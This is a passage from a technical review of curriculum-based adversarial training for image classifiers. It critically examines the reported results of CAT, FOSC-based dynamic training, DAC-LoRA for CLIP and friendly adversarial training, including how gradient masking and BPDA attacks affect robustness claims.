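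DenseNet-161 gives a fairer comparison on SVHN, where the curriculum with batch mixing gained about nine points over fixed-strength training. Even this baseline is uncertain, because the table lists its accuracy against all the attacks together as 55.98%, which cannot exceed its accuracy against any one of them. Yet Cai and colleagues separately described a DenseNet-161 baseline, chosen for its performance against a wider range of attacks, as only 40% to 50% accurate under PGD with three or more steps. The two figures probably come from weights saved at different points in training.

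*SAT* (Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner, 2020) concluded from the 2018 results that the curriculum is not effective alone and needs both batch mixing and quantization. The SVHN figures support this, but the CIFAR-10 figures do so only if the test includes attacks beyond PGD(7). Against PGD(0) to PGD(7), the basic curriculum was clearly better than fixed-strength training.

The comparison also lacks a network trained on mixed batches of all attack strengths from the start, like the control Bengio and colleagues used in their shapes experiment. Without it, the 73.36% on CIFAR-10 could be due more to the variety of attacks than to their order. Cai and colleagues trained such networks but reported their accuracy only against the wider range of attacks.

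The mixed-batch networks had trained against every attack in the table. The fixed-strength networks had trained against only the last of those attacks, so the test favours batch mixing. The test also cannot show whether the mixed-batch networks are robust in general or only against a few familiar attack patterns. Under the wider range of attacks, which included PGD(100), the accuracy of the mixed-batch ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.36% to 2.85%.

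## Quantization and the 2018 results

Batch mixing left CAT's networks resistant to PGD with up to K steps but nearly defenceless against PGD with more. Cai and colleagues pointed out that raising K would only postpone the problem, because an attacker can always take more steps than the trainer did. They instead added quantization, which rounds every input value to one of a few levels before the network processes it. An earlier defence called feature squeezing already used rounding. They acknowledged that attackers could easily break rounding on its own, but claimed that it works in combination with a curriculum.

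### The argument for 16 levels

CAT rounds each input value to a 4-bit number, which allows 16 levels. An attacker can normally change a value by any real number between −ε and ε, but after rounding, the network can receive only a finite number of different images. Cai and colleagues argued that this set is small, so a strong attack will mostly produce the same images as a weak one, and a network trained on weak attacks will already have learned them. Using fewer levels makes the set smaller but also removes information that the classifier needs. Cai and colleagues found 4 bits to be the best compromise but gave no results for other settings.

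If the 16 levels are evenly spaced, they lie at 0, 17, 34 and so on up to 255. The CIFAR-10 budget of 8 is just under half the spacing, so an attacker can push a value to at most one other level. For example, 12 rounds to 17. Lowering it by 8 gives 4, which rounds to 0, but raising it by 8 gives 20, which still rounds to 17.

The attacker can flip 240 of the 256 values to a neighboring level, all except the 16 that already lie on a level. Some flips need a change of only 1, since 8 rounds to 0 and 9 rounds to 17. If all 256 values were equally common, about 2,880 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image could flip, giving 2^2880 possible images, or roughly 10^867. Each flip changes the network's input by 17, more than twice the attacker's budget.

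Two attacks would almost never produce the same image from a set of this size. Even if they agreed on each of the 2,880 values with 99% probability, independently of the others, they would agree on all of them only once in about four trillion images. The set is far too large for a network to memorize, but rounding may still be useful because a network may benefit from training on similar images.

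On SVHN, where the budget is 12, the attacker can move every value to at least one other level, and about two fifths of them to either of two.

### When rounding works

In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) made a similar count for a scheme that replaces each pixel with the nearest of 300 colours. For the median CIFAR-10 image, the attacker could reach about 300^276 combinations. For MNIST with two levels, the attacker could flip only about 47 of the 784 pixels in the median image, because most pixels in handwritten digits are close to black or white, far from the rounding boundary.

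On MNIST with a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, Chen and colleagues checked every rounded image that an attacker could reach and proved that 96.43% of test images would keep their correct label. With a budget of 0.3, 95.67% of the images had too many combinations to check. Cai and colleagues' argument therefore holds when pixel values form well-separated groups and the budget is small, but colour photographs have no such groups.

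Chen and colleagues also rounded the inputs to Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. They attacked it using a 40-step method that accounts for the rounding, with a budget of 8/255.

| Levels | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 256 (no rounding) | 87.25% | 45.50% |
| 32 | 87.20% | 47.20% |
| 16 | 87.09% | 47.11% |
| 8 | 86.51% | 46.80% |
| 2 | 74.59% | 34.30% |

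Rounding to 16 levels added 1.6 points. Training the network further on rounded images brought the total to only 47.18%. In a related experiment with 50 colours, adversarial training on rounded images gave nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training images but no more than 50% on the test images. A network can therefore learn the rounded examples around its training images without becoming robust on new images, which weakens the case for making it retain as many of those examples as possible.

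### The 2018 evaluation

Cai and colleagues measured what they called empirical worst-case accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every attack in a fixed collection:

- PGD(k) for every k from 1 to 10, and for 20, 50 and 100
- the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for an image with a high loss while penalizing any change larger than a threshold, and lowers the threshold by a tenth each time it succeeds in staying below it
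- black-box attacks, which create adversarial examples on a substitute network and then try them on the target

On CIFAR-10, full CAT reached a worst-case accuracy of 65.93% with ResNet-50 and 69.27% with DenseNet-161, compared with 45.39% and 46.18% for fixed-strength training. On SVHN, CAT reached 75.66% and 74.58%, compared with 19.59% and 40.38%. The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 25% on CIFAR-10 and 35% on SVHN, slightly more than DenseNet-161's gains of 23 and 34 percentage points.

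The SVHN baselines are weak. The ResNet-50 baseline had probably failed to learn. The DenseNet-161 baseline overfitted to PGD(10), so Cai and colleagues instead reported the weights with the best worst-case accuracy on validation images. The overfitted network's 88% accuracy under PGD(10) was suspiciously high, since Buckman and colleagues had obtained only 59.63% with the same training method on SVHN.

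### The contribution of each component

Cai and colleagues trained networks with different combinations of the three components to separate their effects. Each table cell gives the worst-case accuracy in per cent, first without quantization and then with it.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | SVHN, ResNet-50 | SVHN, DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength | 45.39 → 46.27 | 46.18 → 47.04 | 19.59 → 19.59 | 40.38 → 61.86 |
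| Batch mixing, no curriculum | 38.69 → 39.90 | 33.82 → 35.33 | 32.65 → 72.67 | 29.03 → 41.88 |
| Basic curriculum | 41.09 → 62.78 | 41.40 → 61.25 | 0.00 → 62.39 | 0.01 → 67.79 |
| Curriculum with batch mixing | 2.85 → 65.93 | 1.20 → 69.27 | 0.43 → 75.66 | 0.25 → 74.58 |

Without quantization, every curriculum network did worse than the fixed-strength baseline. The curriculum was meant to prevent overfitting to a strong attack, but on CIFAR-10 the baseline barely had this problem. Its ResNet-50 classified 45.78% of images correctly under the attacks up to PGD(7), and 45.39% once the stronger and black-box attacks were included. With the basic curriculum, accuracy fell from 67.48% to 41.09% in the same comparison, and with batch mixing it fell much further.

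On SVHN, the DenseNet-161 baseline could overfit to PGD(10). With the curriculum and batch mixing, the network instead overfit to all the attacks up to PGD(10). It scored 65.16% against those attacks together and 0.25% against the full collection.

Quantization reverses these results. It raised the mixed-batch curriculum's score on CIFAR-10 by 63 points for ResNet-50 and 68 for DenseNet-161, but raised the score of fixed-strength training by less than one point. Cai and colleagues explained that once the inputs are rounded, strong attacks no longer find adversarial examples that weak attacks miss. Consistent with this, the quantized ResNet-50's score of 65.93% is fairly close to the 73.36% that the unquantized network achieved against weak attacks alone.

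The SVHN results fit this explanation less well. The larger budget there lets an attacker reach many more rounded images, so rounding should help less. Yet rounding added 21 points for DenseNet-161 with fixed-strength training and 40 points for ResNet-50 with batch mixing alone. The two datasets differ in other ways, but the results suggest that rounding helps most when a network has overfitted to its training attacks, rather than when the attacker can reach few rounded images.

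It is also unclear whether the two scores in each cell were measured on the same weights. The paper calls quantization an inference-time technique that can be added to any model, but also argues that the network learns the rounded examples during training.

### The case for the curriculum

Cai and colleagues tested whether batch mixing makes the curriculum unnecessary by training networks with mixed batches and quantization but without the curriculum. On CIFAR-10, these networks scored 39.90% with ResNet-50 and 35.33% with DenseNet-161, while full CAT scored 65.93% and 69.27%. On SVHN, the curriculum added 33 points for DenseNet-161 but only three for ResNet-50.

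This is the best evidence in the paper that the order of the attacks matters, because both groups of networks trained on mixtures of attacks. However, the order had the opposite effect without quantization. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, mixed batches alone scored 38.69%, and the curriculum with mixed batches scored 2.85%. Cai and colleagues suggested that networks trained on mixed batches from the start lose some resistance to weak attacks but gain resistance to strong ones. Quantization is supposed to deal with the strong attacks, so the loss is no longer worthwhile.

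The argument depends on whether quantization really stops strong attacks. If it only prevents the attacks in the collection from finding adversarial examples, the networks trained without a curriculum would be more robust. Cai and colleagues also gave only one score for each combination and did not report how much it varied between training runs.

### The overfitting curves

Cai and colleagues' main evidence that CAT reduces overfitting is a graph of worst-case accuracy during training for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. With fixed-strength training, accuracy on test images peaked at about 45% and then declined, while accuracy on training images continued to rise. Rice and colleagues named this pattern robust overfitting two years later. CAT improved more slowly at first, but it overtook the baseline after lesson 4, at about the time the baseline peaked, and eventually exceeded 60%.

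The CAT curve must show a quantized network, because no unquantized ResNet-50 trained with the curriculum scored more than 41.09% in this test. The graph therefore shows the combined effect of the curriculum and quantization, and probably of batch mixing too. CAT's return to its best weights after each lesson may also have helped. The headline comparison is fairer in this respect, because the baseline's 45.39% is close to its peak.

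The graph does not test Cai and colleagues' original hypothesis about overfitting to the attack either. If rounding interfered with the attacks, the CAT curve could also have kept rising after the network stopped becoming more robust.

### Clean accuracy

Cai and colleagues compared the clean accuracy of full CAT with that of ordinary training on the same networks.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | CAT | Difference (points) |
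|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 94.31% | 88.49% | −5.82 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 95.70% | 90.36% | −5.34 |
| SVHN, ResNet-50 | 95.66% | 95.30% | −0.36 |
| SVHN, DenseNet-161 | 96.65% | 95.20% | −1.45 |

They said the losses were modest because the curriculum and batch mixing include unaltered images in training. Rounding probably accounts for little of the loss. When Chen and colleagues rounded the inputs of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 16 levels and trained it further on rounded images, its clean accuracy fell from 95.01% to 94.22%.

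The table does not show whether CAT has higher clean accuracy than fixed-strength training, because the paper gives no clean accuracy for its baselines. The nearest comparison is with the wide network of Mądry and colleagues, whose clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell 7.9 points to 87.3%. CAT lost two or three points less, but on different networks. Any gain could also come from the unaltered images in each batch.

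### How rounding blocks gradients

PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and rounding removes it. As an input value rises, its rounded version stays constant and then jumps by 17, so the slope of the rounding function is zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the original image is the network's own gradient multiplied by this slope, which is zero almost everywhere. PGD uses the sign of the gradient, which is then also zero, so PGD starting from the unaltered image never changes it, however many steps it takes.

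At least some attacks in the 2018 evaluation worked, because otherwise ResNet-50's worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 would have equalled its clean accuracy of 88.49%. But Cai and colleagues did not explain how their attacks dealt with the rounding. One possibility is that PGD failed completely and the black-box attacks, which take gradients from another network, caused all the errors. Another is that the researchers attacked the network without its rounding step and then rounded the finished images.

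An attack that ignores the rounding is much weaker than it appears. At a budget of 8, a value that can flip does so in only one direction. If the attack pushes it the other way, the rounding erases the change, as in the earlier example of raising 12 to 20. This would happen to about half of these values if the attack's direction were unrelated to the rounding boundaries. Rounding would disrupt perturbations carefully adjusted over many small steps particularly easily.

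Athalye and colleagues developed a way to attack through such a step, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For a classifier that rounds its inputs, each iteration works as follows:

1. Round the current image and calculate the network's loss on the result.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the rounded image.
3. Treat the rounding as if it had a slope of 1, and use this gradient to update the unrounded image.
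4. Project the image back into the budget and repeat.

The approximation works because a rounded image is close to the original. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations than usual. Chen and colleagues used a more refined approximation in the experiments above. To calculate the gradient, they replaced the rounding with a weighted average of all the levels, giving the nearest levels the most weight.

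Athalye and colleagues used BPDA on ImageNet to get past reduced colour depth, the same kind of rounding that CAT uses. Thermometer encoding is closer to CAT because it also combines discrete inputs with adversarial training. It represents each value as a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. Its inventors trained a CIFAR-10 network with a seven-step attack designed for such inputs and reported 80% robust accuracy. BPDA reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues listed for adversarial training without the encoding. They attributed the result to a training attack that was too weak to prepare the network for a better one.

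### Gradient masking in CAT

Sitawarin and colleagues left CAT out of their experiments. In a footnote, they said they had found gradient obfuscation, another name for gradient masking, in CAT, and that its non-differentiable component makes it hard to compare with other methods. They were familiar with the problem, since their co-author Wagner had also co-authored the 2018 work on obfuscated gradients. But they gave no figures or description of their test, so readers cannot check the finding. The footnote also describes CAT as a schedule for ε, although CAT keeps ε constant. The paper's introduction lists CAT among the methods that its own technique outperforms, without any results for CAT.

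The 2018 figures support the suspicion. Cai et al. and Chen et al. both found that rounding to 16 levels adds only a point or two for fixed-strength training on CIFAR-10. The gains of more than 60 points occurred in networks that had almost no robustness without rounding. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports that rounding the values inside adversarially trained networks barely changes their accuracy under BPDA. For networks trained with a budget of 8 and attacked with a budget of 6, accuracy was 62.91% without rounding and between 62.95% and 63.23% with it.

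CAT's scores are also much higher than those later methods achieved under better attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues tested six methods on CIFAR-10, and none exceeded 51% accuracy under AutoAttack, even with a large network.

The black-box attacks in the 2018 evaluation do not rule out masking, because Cai and colleagues did not report separate results for each attack on the quantized networks. Black-box attacks can also miss most adversarial examples. Examples transferred from another network reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding only to 67%, while BPDA reduced it to 30%.

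Standard tests can still miss gradient masking. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes classifiers with a small network added in front that makes gradient attacks fail, even though every part is differentiable. The paper estimates that randomized combinations of these classifiers achieve near-record accuracy under AutoAttack but almost zero under adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence.

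No published work appears to have tested CAT with an adaptive attack. Such a test would be fairly simple, because Cai and colleagues released their training and evaluation scripts and BPDA needs only a small change to PGD. Until someone runs it, CAT's worst-case accuracies are upper limits on its robustness, and the true figures could be much lower, as they were for thermometer encoding.

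## Measuring attack strength by convergence instead of step count

Wang and colleagues kept CAT's weak-to-strong order but measured attack strength by how close the attack on each image had come to converging, rather than by the number of PGD steps. They argued that extra steps can overshoot the worst perturbation and produce a weaker adversarial example, as happens when PGD(5) is extended to PGD(7) in the one-peak example above. Their method uses neither quantization nor batch mixing, so it tests the weak-to-strong order more directly than full CAT does.

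### The first-order stationary condition

Their measure is the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. Call the original image x₀, the altered image x′ and the perturbation δ = x′ − x₀, and let g be the gradient of the loss at x′. FOSC is then:

c(x′) = max over z of ⟨z − x′, g⟩

Here z can be any image within the budget around x₀. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies matching components and adds the results. If the gradient were the same everywhere within the budget, ⟨z − x′, g⟩ would be the exact change in loss from moving x′ to z. FOSC therefore estimates how much further the attacker could raise the loss. It is never negative, because z can equal x′, and it falls towards zero as the attack converges. Wang and colleagues adapted it from the Frank–Wolfe gap, a measure of convergence for optimization within limits.

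Finding the maximum needs no search. Splitting z − x′ into (z − x₀) and −δ gives:

c(x′) = max over z of ⟨z − x₀, g⟩ − ⟨δ, g⟩

Only the first term depends on z. Each component of z − x₀ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, so the best choice is ε with the same sign as the gradient component gᵢ, which contributes ε|gᵢ|. The sum of these contributions is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient, ‖g‖₁, which is the sum of the components' absolute values. The result is:

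c(x′) = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨δ, g⟩

For each input value, FOSC multiplies the size of the loss gradient by the distance the value can still move in the direction that raises the loss, then adds up the results. PGD already calculates this gradient for its next step, so checking FOSC adds little computation.

In a simple example, an image has two input values, the budget is 8 and the attack takes steps of 4. The gradient at the start is (0.5, −0.25), so the attack raises the first value and lowers the second.

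| Steps taken | Perturbation δ | Gradient g | ε‖g‖₁ | ⟨δ, g⟩ | FOSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0.5, −0.25) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | (4, −4) | (0.5, −0.25) | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, same gradient | (8, −8) | (0.5, −0.25) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2, first slope reversed | (8, −8) | (−0.5, −0.25) | 6 | −2 | 8 |

The last two rows show the same perturbation on two different networks. On one, both values have reached the edge that their slopes point to, so the attack has converged. On the other, the attack has overshot a peak. The first value could move back by up to 16 at a slope of 0.5, which gives a FOSC of 8. The two attacks would count as equally strong if measured by step count.

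A FOSC of zero does not guarantee that the attack has found the worst perturbation. In the two-peak example above, PGD(4) stopped at the small peak, where the gradient and therefore FOSC are zero. Gradient masking can also produce a zero. For example, if a network rounds its inputs, FOSC would usually be zero before any attack had begun.

### FOSC and the strength of an attack

To check the measure, Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network with PGD(10) and used the same attack on the test images. They sorted the resulting images by FOSC into 20 groups, covering values from 0 to 0.1. As FOSC decreased across the groups, accuracy fell and loss rose, both roughly linearly.

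During the attack, FOSC fell consistently towards zero on all 20 randomly chosen images, while the loss levelled off at very different values. A single FOSC threshold can therefore apply to every image, whereas a single loss threshold would be too high for some and too low for others.

However, FOSC depends on the size of the gradient as well as on the attack's progress. When the network classifies an image with extreme confidence, the gradient of cross-entropy can be tiny, making FOSC low even if the attack has barely changed the image. Such images must have been too few to weaken the correlation much in this experiment, but they could be more common in other networks.

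### One-step attacks for the first 20 epochs

Wang and colleagues also used FOSC to test directly whether training should start with weak attacks. They measured it at epochs 10, 60 and 100 of a 120-epoch training run with fixed attack strength. FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 than later, so PGD converged most easily on the least trained network. They took this as a sign that the network was overfitting to strong attacks early in training.

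Wang and colleagues then replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs and left the other 100 unchanged. The final network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout. PGD also converged better on it, with over 35% of examples reaching a FOSC below 0.1, up from under 30%. They concluded that strong attacks are unnecessary early in training and may even reduce final robustness.

This is better evidence that the order of the attacks matters than the 2018 ablations, because no other component of CAT was present, but it does not establish that overfitting was the cause. PGD might converge easily on a barely trained network because the loss is still smooth, and robust overfitting usually appears later in training.

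The experiment also used an attack that can cause catastrophic overfitting. Twenty epochs may have been too few for it to occur, and the PGD epochs that followed could have reversed it if it did, as PGD training did for Li, Jana and colleagues.

### The dynamic training algorithm

Wang and colleagues turned this finding into a method called dynamic adversarial training. It sets a FOSC threshold for each epoch t:

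cₜ = max( c_max − t · c_max / T′, 0 )

The threshold starts at c_max and falls in a straight line to zero at epoch T′, shortly before training ends. For each batch, training proceeds as follows:

1. Move each image to a random point within its budget.
2. Apply one PGD step to every image whose attack is still running.
3. Calculate FOSC for each image, and stop the attack on those whose FOSC is below cₜ.
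4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every attack has stopped or the maximum number of PGD steps is reached.
5. Update the weights using the altered images.

The formula in the published pseudocode reverses the stopping rule in step 3, continuing the attack only on images at or below the threshold. The comment beside the formula and the main text both agree with step 3.

For CIFAR-10, c_max was 0.5, T′ was 100 out of 120 epochs, and PGD took at most ten steps of ε/4. The threshold therefore fell by 0.005 per epoch. Suppose an image's FOSC after successive steps is 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.04. The attack would stop after two steps at epoch 0 (threshold 0.5), three at epoch 50 (threshold 0.25) and four at epoch 90 (threshold 0.05). From epoch 100 onwards the threshold is zero, so almost every image gets all ten steps, as in fixed-strength training.

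Unlike CAT, dynamic training gives different images in the same batch different numbers of steps. It also needs no validation set to decide when to strengthen the attack, because its schedule is fixed in advance, whereas CAT waits until the network stops improving. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) criticizes both methods for needing expert knowledge to tune the sequence. In dynamic training, someone has to choose the FOSC values for each stage. Wang and colleagues suggested estimating c_max from the average FOSC of a batch of FGSM examples. They chose the linear decrease because it was simple and worked well, and said that other schedules might too.

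### The convergence theorem

Wang and colleagues also proved that training with imperfect attacks can converge. Let R(θ) be the average loss on the training images under the worst perturbations, and τ the highest FOSC of the examples used in training. With a suitable learning rate and enough updates T, the theorem gives:

average of E‖∇R(θ)‖² over the T updates ≤ 4σ√(SΔ/T) + 2B²τ/μ

The left side is zero if the weights stay at a stationary point, where small changes to them no longer reduce the loss. On the right, σ² is an upper limit on the random variation between batches, Δ is the initial loss minus the lowest possible loss, and S measures how quickly the gradient of R can change. B measures how much a change to an image can alter the gradient for the weights. The first term shrinks as training goes on, halving each time T quadruples. The second does not shrink with T and disappears only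 if the attacks converge completely.

The constant μ comes from the assumption that the loss is strongly concave in the image within the budget, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. A strongly concave loss has only one peak, so an example with a low FOSC must be close to the worst one, at a distance of at most √(τ/μ). The proof uses the smoothness of the loss to show that training on this example gives nearly the same weight update as training on the worst one. Without strong concavity, a low FOSC doesn't guarantee that the example is close to the worst one, because an attack could converge on a small peak far from the highest one.

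Real networks do not satisfy this assumption. Mądry and colleagues found many separate peaks in the loss around the same image. Along a straight line between two of them, the loss was convex and dipped in the middle, which is impossible for a strongly concave function. There is also a mathematical reason to expect this, since networks built from common components such as ReLU are linear within small regions of the input, so cross-entropy is convex there. Wang and colleagues justified the assumption by citing earlier work on a related form of robust optimization.

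The theorem's bound is tightest when τ is small, so even if its assumptions held, it would support using attacks that converge well from the first epoch rather than a curriculum. At most, it limits how much harm the weak early attacks can do. The algorithm also does not guarantee a small τ, because PGD may run out of steps before an image reaches the threshold.

The theorem also covers only the training loss, and a network can reach a stationary point on its training images while robust overfitting makes it worse on test images. *A Closer Look at Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Shi and Liu, 2024) addresses generalization. Its first bound on a network's expected loss under attack includes the average training loss over all iterations, the complexity of the family of networks, and a penalty for each change in the distribution of adversarial examples between iterations. Later changes carry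 more weight.

Shi and Liu used this penalty to explain why curricula improve robustness. But an upper bound on the loss does not prove that a curriculum lowers the loss. They also assume that the attack finds the worst perturbation at every training iteration, while a curriculum deliberately uses attacks that do not.

### Tests of the step-count curriculum

Wang and colleagues compared dynamic training with fixed-strength training and a step-count curriculum on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They used the eight-layer network and the wide network design of Mądry and colleagues. All figures in the table are percentages.

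| Network | Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD(20) | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer | Fixed strength | 66.31 | 48.65 | 40.02 | 36.33 |
| Eight-layer | Step-count curriculum | 72.40 | 50.47 | 40.12 | 35.77 |
| Eight-layer | Dynamic | 72.17 | 52.81 | 42.40 | 37.26 |
| Wide | Fixed strength | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| Wide | Step-count curriculum | 77.43 | 57.17 | 46.06 | 42.28 |
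| Wide | Dynamic | 85.03 | 63.53 | 48.70 | 47.27 |

On the eight-layer network, the step-count curriculum raised clean accuracy by six points and left accuracy under PGD(20) almost unchanged. This fits the claim that a curriculum improves clean accuracy without reducing robustness. On the wide network, however, the curriculum's clean accuracy was almost ten points below that of fixed-strength training, and its accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack was 4.5 points lower.

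Part of the disagreement may come from the wide network's baseline. Wang and colleagues took its four figures from Mądry and colleagues' 2017 results and did not report a fixed-strength wide network of their own. They said they used the same settings, but differences in code, learning rate or training length could still affect the results. The eight-layer comparison is more reliable because they trained that baseline themselves.

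The borrowed baseline is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because dynamic training reached 85.03% clean accuracy on the same wide network. That is only 2.3 points below the baseline and 7.6 points above the step-count curriculum. Something specific to the curriculum, or to how the team ran it, must have lowered its clean accuracy.

Network size could also explain some of the difference. The eight-layer network reached 89.39% clean accuracy with ordinary training. Fixed-strength adversarial training lowered that by 23 points, compared with 7.9 points for the wide network, so a curriculum had more lost accuracy to recover in the smaller network. This could explain why the wide network gained less, but not why it lost ten points.

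It is also unclear how closely the curriculum matched CAT, though Wang and colleagues probably tested the basic curriculum. They described it only as PGD with a gradually increasing number of steps and did not mention batch mixing or quantization. Its scores under PGD(20) are close to the 41.09% that Cai and colleagues reported for the basic curriculum on ResNet-50, and far from those they reported with batch mixing or quantization, although the attacks and networks differed.

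The step size may also have differed. Wang and colleagues said that all their adversarially trained models used steps of ε/4 and a random start, but also that the baselines followed the settings in their original papers. CAT originally used steps of ε/k, so fixed steps of ε/4 would have weakened its early lessons.

In both networks, the curriculum helped most against weak attacks. On the eight-layer network, its advantage over fixed-strength training fell from 1.8 points under FGSM to 0.1 under PGD(20), and it did 0.6 points worse under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Dynamic training did better than fixed-strength training under all three attacks, but its advantage also shrank, from 4.2 points to 2.4 and then 0.9. On the wide network, dynamic training's advantage shrank from 7.4 points to 0.5. AutoAttack did not yet exist, so these results don't show whether any advantage would hold under a more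 demanding test.

Wang and colleagues also tested their networks on adversarial examples made on other networks, and took the results as evidence that weak early attacks improve robustness. On CIFAR-10, the eight-layer networks scored about 66% after fixed-strength training, 71–72% after the step-count curriculum and 72–73% after dynamic training. But these scores are within about 1.3 points of the networks' clean accuracy. Against the transferred Carlini–Wagner attack, dynamic training scored 72.85%, above its clean accuracy of 72.17%. The transferred attacks hardly affected the networks, so the differences in score mostly reflect differences in clean accuracy.

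When the team trained eight-layer networks with smaller perturbation budgets, the gain in robustness from weak early attacks tended to shrink, and it was smallest at 2/255. They attributed this to the attack's task being easier within a small budget.

By the end of training, PGD converged best on the dynamically trained network. Over 40% of the FOSC values were close to zero, compared with just over 30% for the step-count curriculum and under 30% for fixed-strength training. Dynamic and fixed-strength training used almost the same attack in the final 20 epochs, so the difference between their results came from the earlier epochs.

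*Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by a different team, compared fixed-strength training and CAT on CIFAR-10, using networks all trained in the same study. CAT raised clean accuracy from 71.03% to 73.02%, but lowered accuracy under PGD(20) from 41.01% to 40.65% and under AutoAttack from 35.70% to 34.61%. The direction matches the eight-layer result, with a smaller gain in clean accuracy and a slight loss of robustness.

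The 2025 test used CAT's rules for moving between lessons and restoring the best weights. But *Ignition Phase* elsewhere describes CAT as increasing the perturbation size, so the test may not have varied only the number of steps.

### Adapting vision-language models

FOSC has since been used for more than training image classifiers from scratch. *DAC-LoRA* (Umrajkar, 2025) uses it to adapt CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to new classification tasks. The method builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B. A layer's output for an input x is then Wx + γBAx, where γ is a scaling factor.

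The attack follows the dynamic algorithm, stopping on each image once its FOSC falls below a linearly decreasing threshold. Umrajkar set the initial threshold to 0.1, a fifth of the value Wang and colleagues used. The loss combines cross-entropy on the altered images with a term that keeps the model's internal features for each altered image similar to those for the original. Training lasted 500 iterations with batches of 128.

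Umrajkar compared the method with LoRA training on unaltered images and on fixed-strength PGD examples. The models learned from only four labelled images per class. The table shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD(20), in per cent, for ViT-B/16, one of the two CLIP versions compared.

| Training method | Caltech101 (objects) | DTD (textures) | Oxford Pets | UCF101 (human actions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
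| Unaltered images | 95.16 / 29.19 | 63.73 / 6.68 | 80.99 / 10.08 | 80.44 / 4.00 |
| Fixed-strength PGD | 82.60 / 61.01 | 37.59 / 19.50 | 4.80 / 3.24 | 1.14 / 1.14 |
| FOSC curriculum | 94.20 / 72.86 | 55.20 / 31.44 | 81.98 / 44.45 | 71.85 / 37.75 |

The curriculum had the highest robust accuracy on all four datasets, and the other version of CLIP gave the same ranking. But the fixed-strength baseline failed completely on Oxford Pets and UCF101. Its 1.14% on UCF101 is about what random guessing among 101 classes would achieve. Comparing against a failed network exaggerates the benefit of the curriculum, as with CAT's ResNet-50 baseline on SVHN. The failures suggest that strong attacks can prevent learning when a model starts with few examples, though better settings might have avoided them.

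The attack budget is also uncertain. The description of this comparison gives 2/255 for training with the curriculum and 8/255 for testing, but the curriculum's robust accuracies are identical to those in a second table for training and testing at 2/255. When both budgets were 8/255, robust accuracy was lower, at 65.27% on Caltech101 and 27.45% on Oxford Pets. The main results therefore probably apply to the smaller budget, and the fixed-strength baseline's training budget is unclear.

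Increasing the number of training images from four to 16 per class raised robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255 on every dataset with both versions of CLIP. At 8/255, it lowered robust accuracy in seven of the eight cases.

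## Stopping the attack early for each example

Dynamic training stops each attack at a hand-chosen level of convergence. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* uses a simpler criterion, which is whether the network still labels the image correctly after each PGD step. Its method, friendly adversarial training, ends the attack at the first mistake or a few steps later. As training makes the network more robust, PGD needs more steps to fool it, so the attacks become stronger.

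### The mildest mistake within the budget

Fixed-strength training looks for the image within the budget that has the highest loss. Friendly adversarial training considers only the images that the network gets wrong by a clear margin ρ, and chooses the one with the lowest loss:

x̃ = argmin over x′ of L(x′, y), subject to L(x′, y) − min over c of L(x′, c) ≥ ρ

L(x′, c) is the loss the network would have if c were the correct label, so it is smallest for the label the network predicts. With cross-entropy, the difference on the left of the condition is the logarithm of the ratio of the predicted label's probability to the correct label's probability.

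For example, suppose ρ is 0.1 and an attacker can alter a picture of a bird in three ways. The network gives the first altered picture a 45% chance of being a bird and a 50% chance of being a deer. The chances are 30% and 60% for the second, and 1% and 98% for the third. All three meet the condition. Fixed-strength training would use the third picture, with a loss of 4.61, while friendly training would use the first, with a loss of 0.80. If no picture within the budget meets the condition, friendly training also uses the one with the highest loss.

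The paper justifies this choice with an upper bound on robust error, the share of images for which some perturbation within the budget fools the network. Robust error counts an image once, however wrong the network is about it. A loss of at least 1 for every mistake therefore gives an upper bound even when the mistakes are mild, and this bound is tighter than one based on the worst mistakes. A tighter bound describes a given network's error more accurately, but it does not prove that training on mild mistakes makes a network more robust. The bound also holds only if the search finds a mistake whenever one exists, which PGD cannot guarantee.

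### Early-stopped PGD

The method approximates this objective by checking the network's answer before every PGD step. It has a maximum number of steps K and a tolerance τ, the number of extra steps allowed after a mistake:

1. Start from the original image.
2. If the network labels the current image correctly, take a PGD step.
3. If the label is wrong and τ is above zero, lower τ by one and take a step.
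4. If the label is wrong and τ is zero, stop.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack stops or has taken K steps.

Setting τ equal to K gives ordinary PGD(K). The margin ρ does not appear in the algorithm, but τ times the step size has roughly the same effect.

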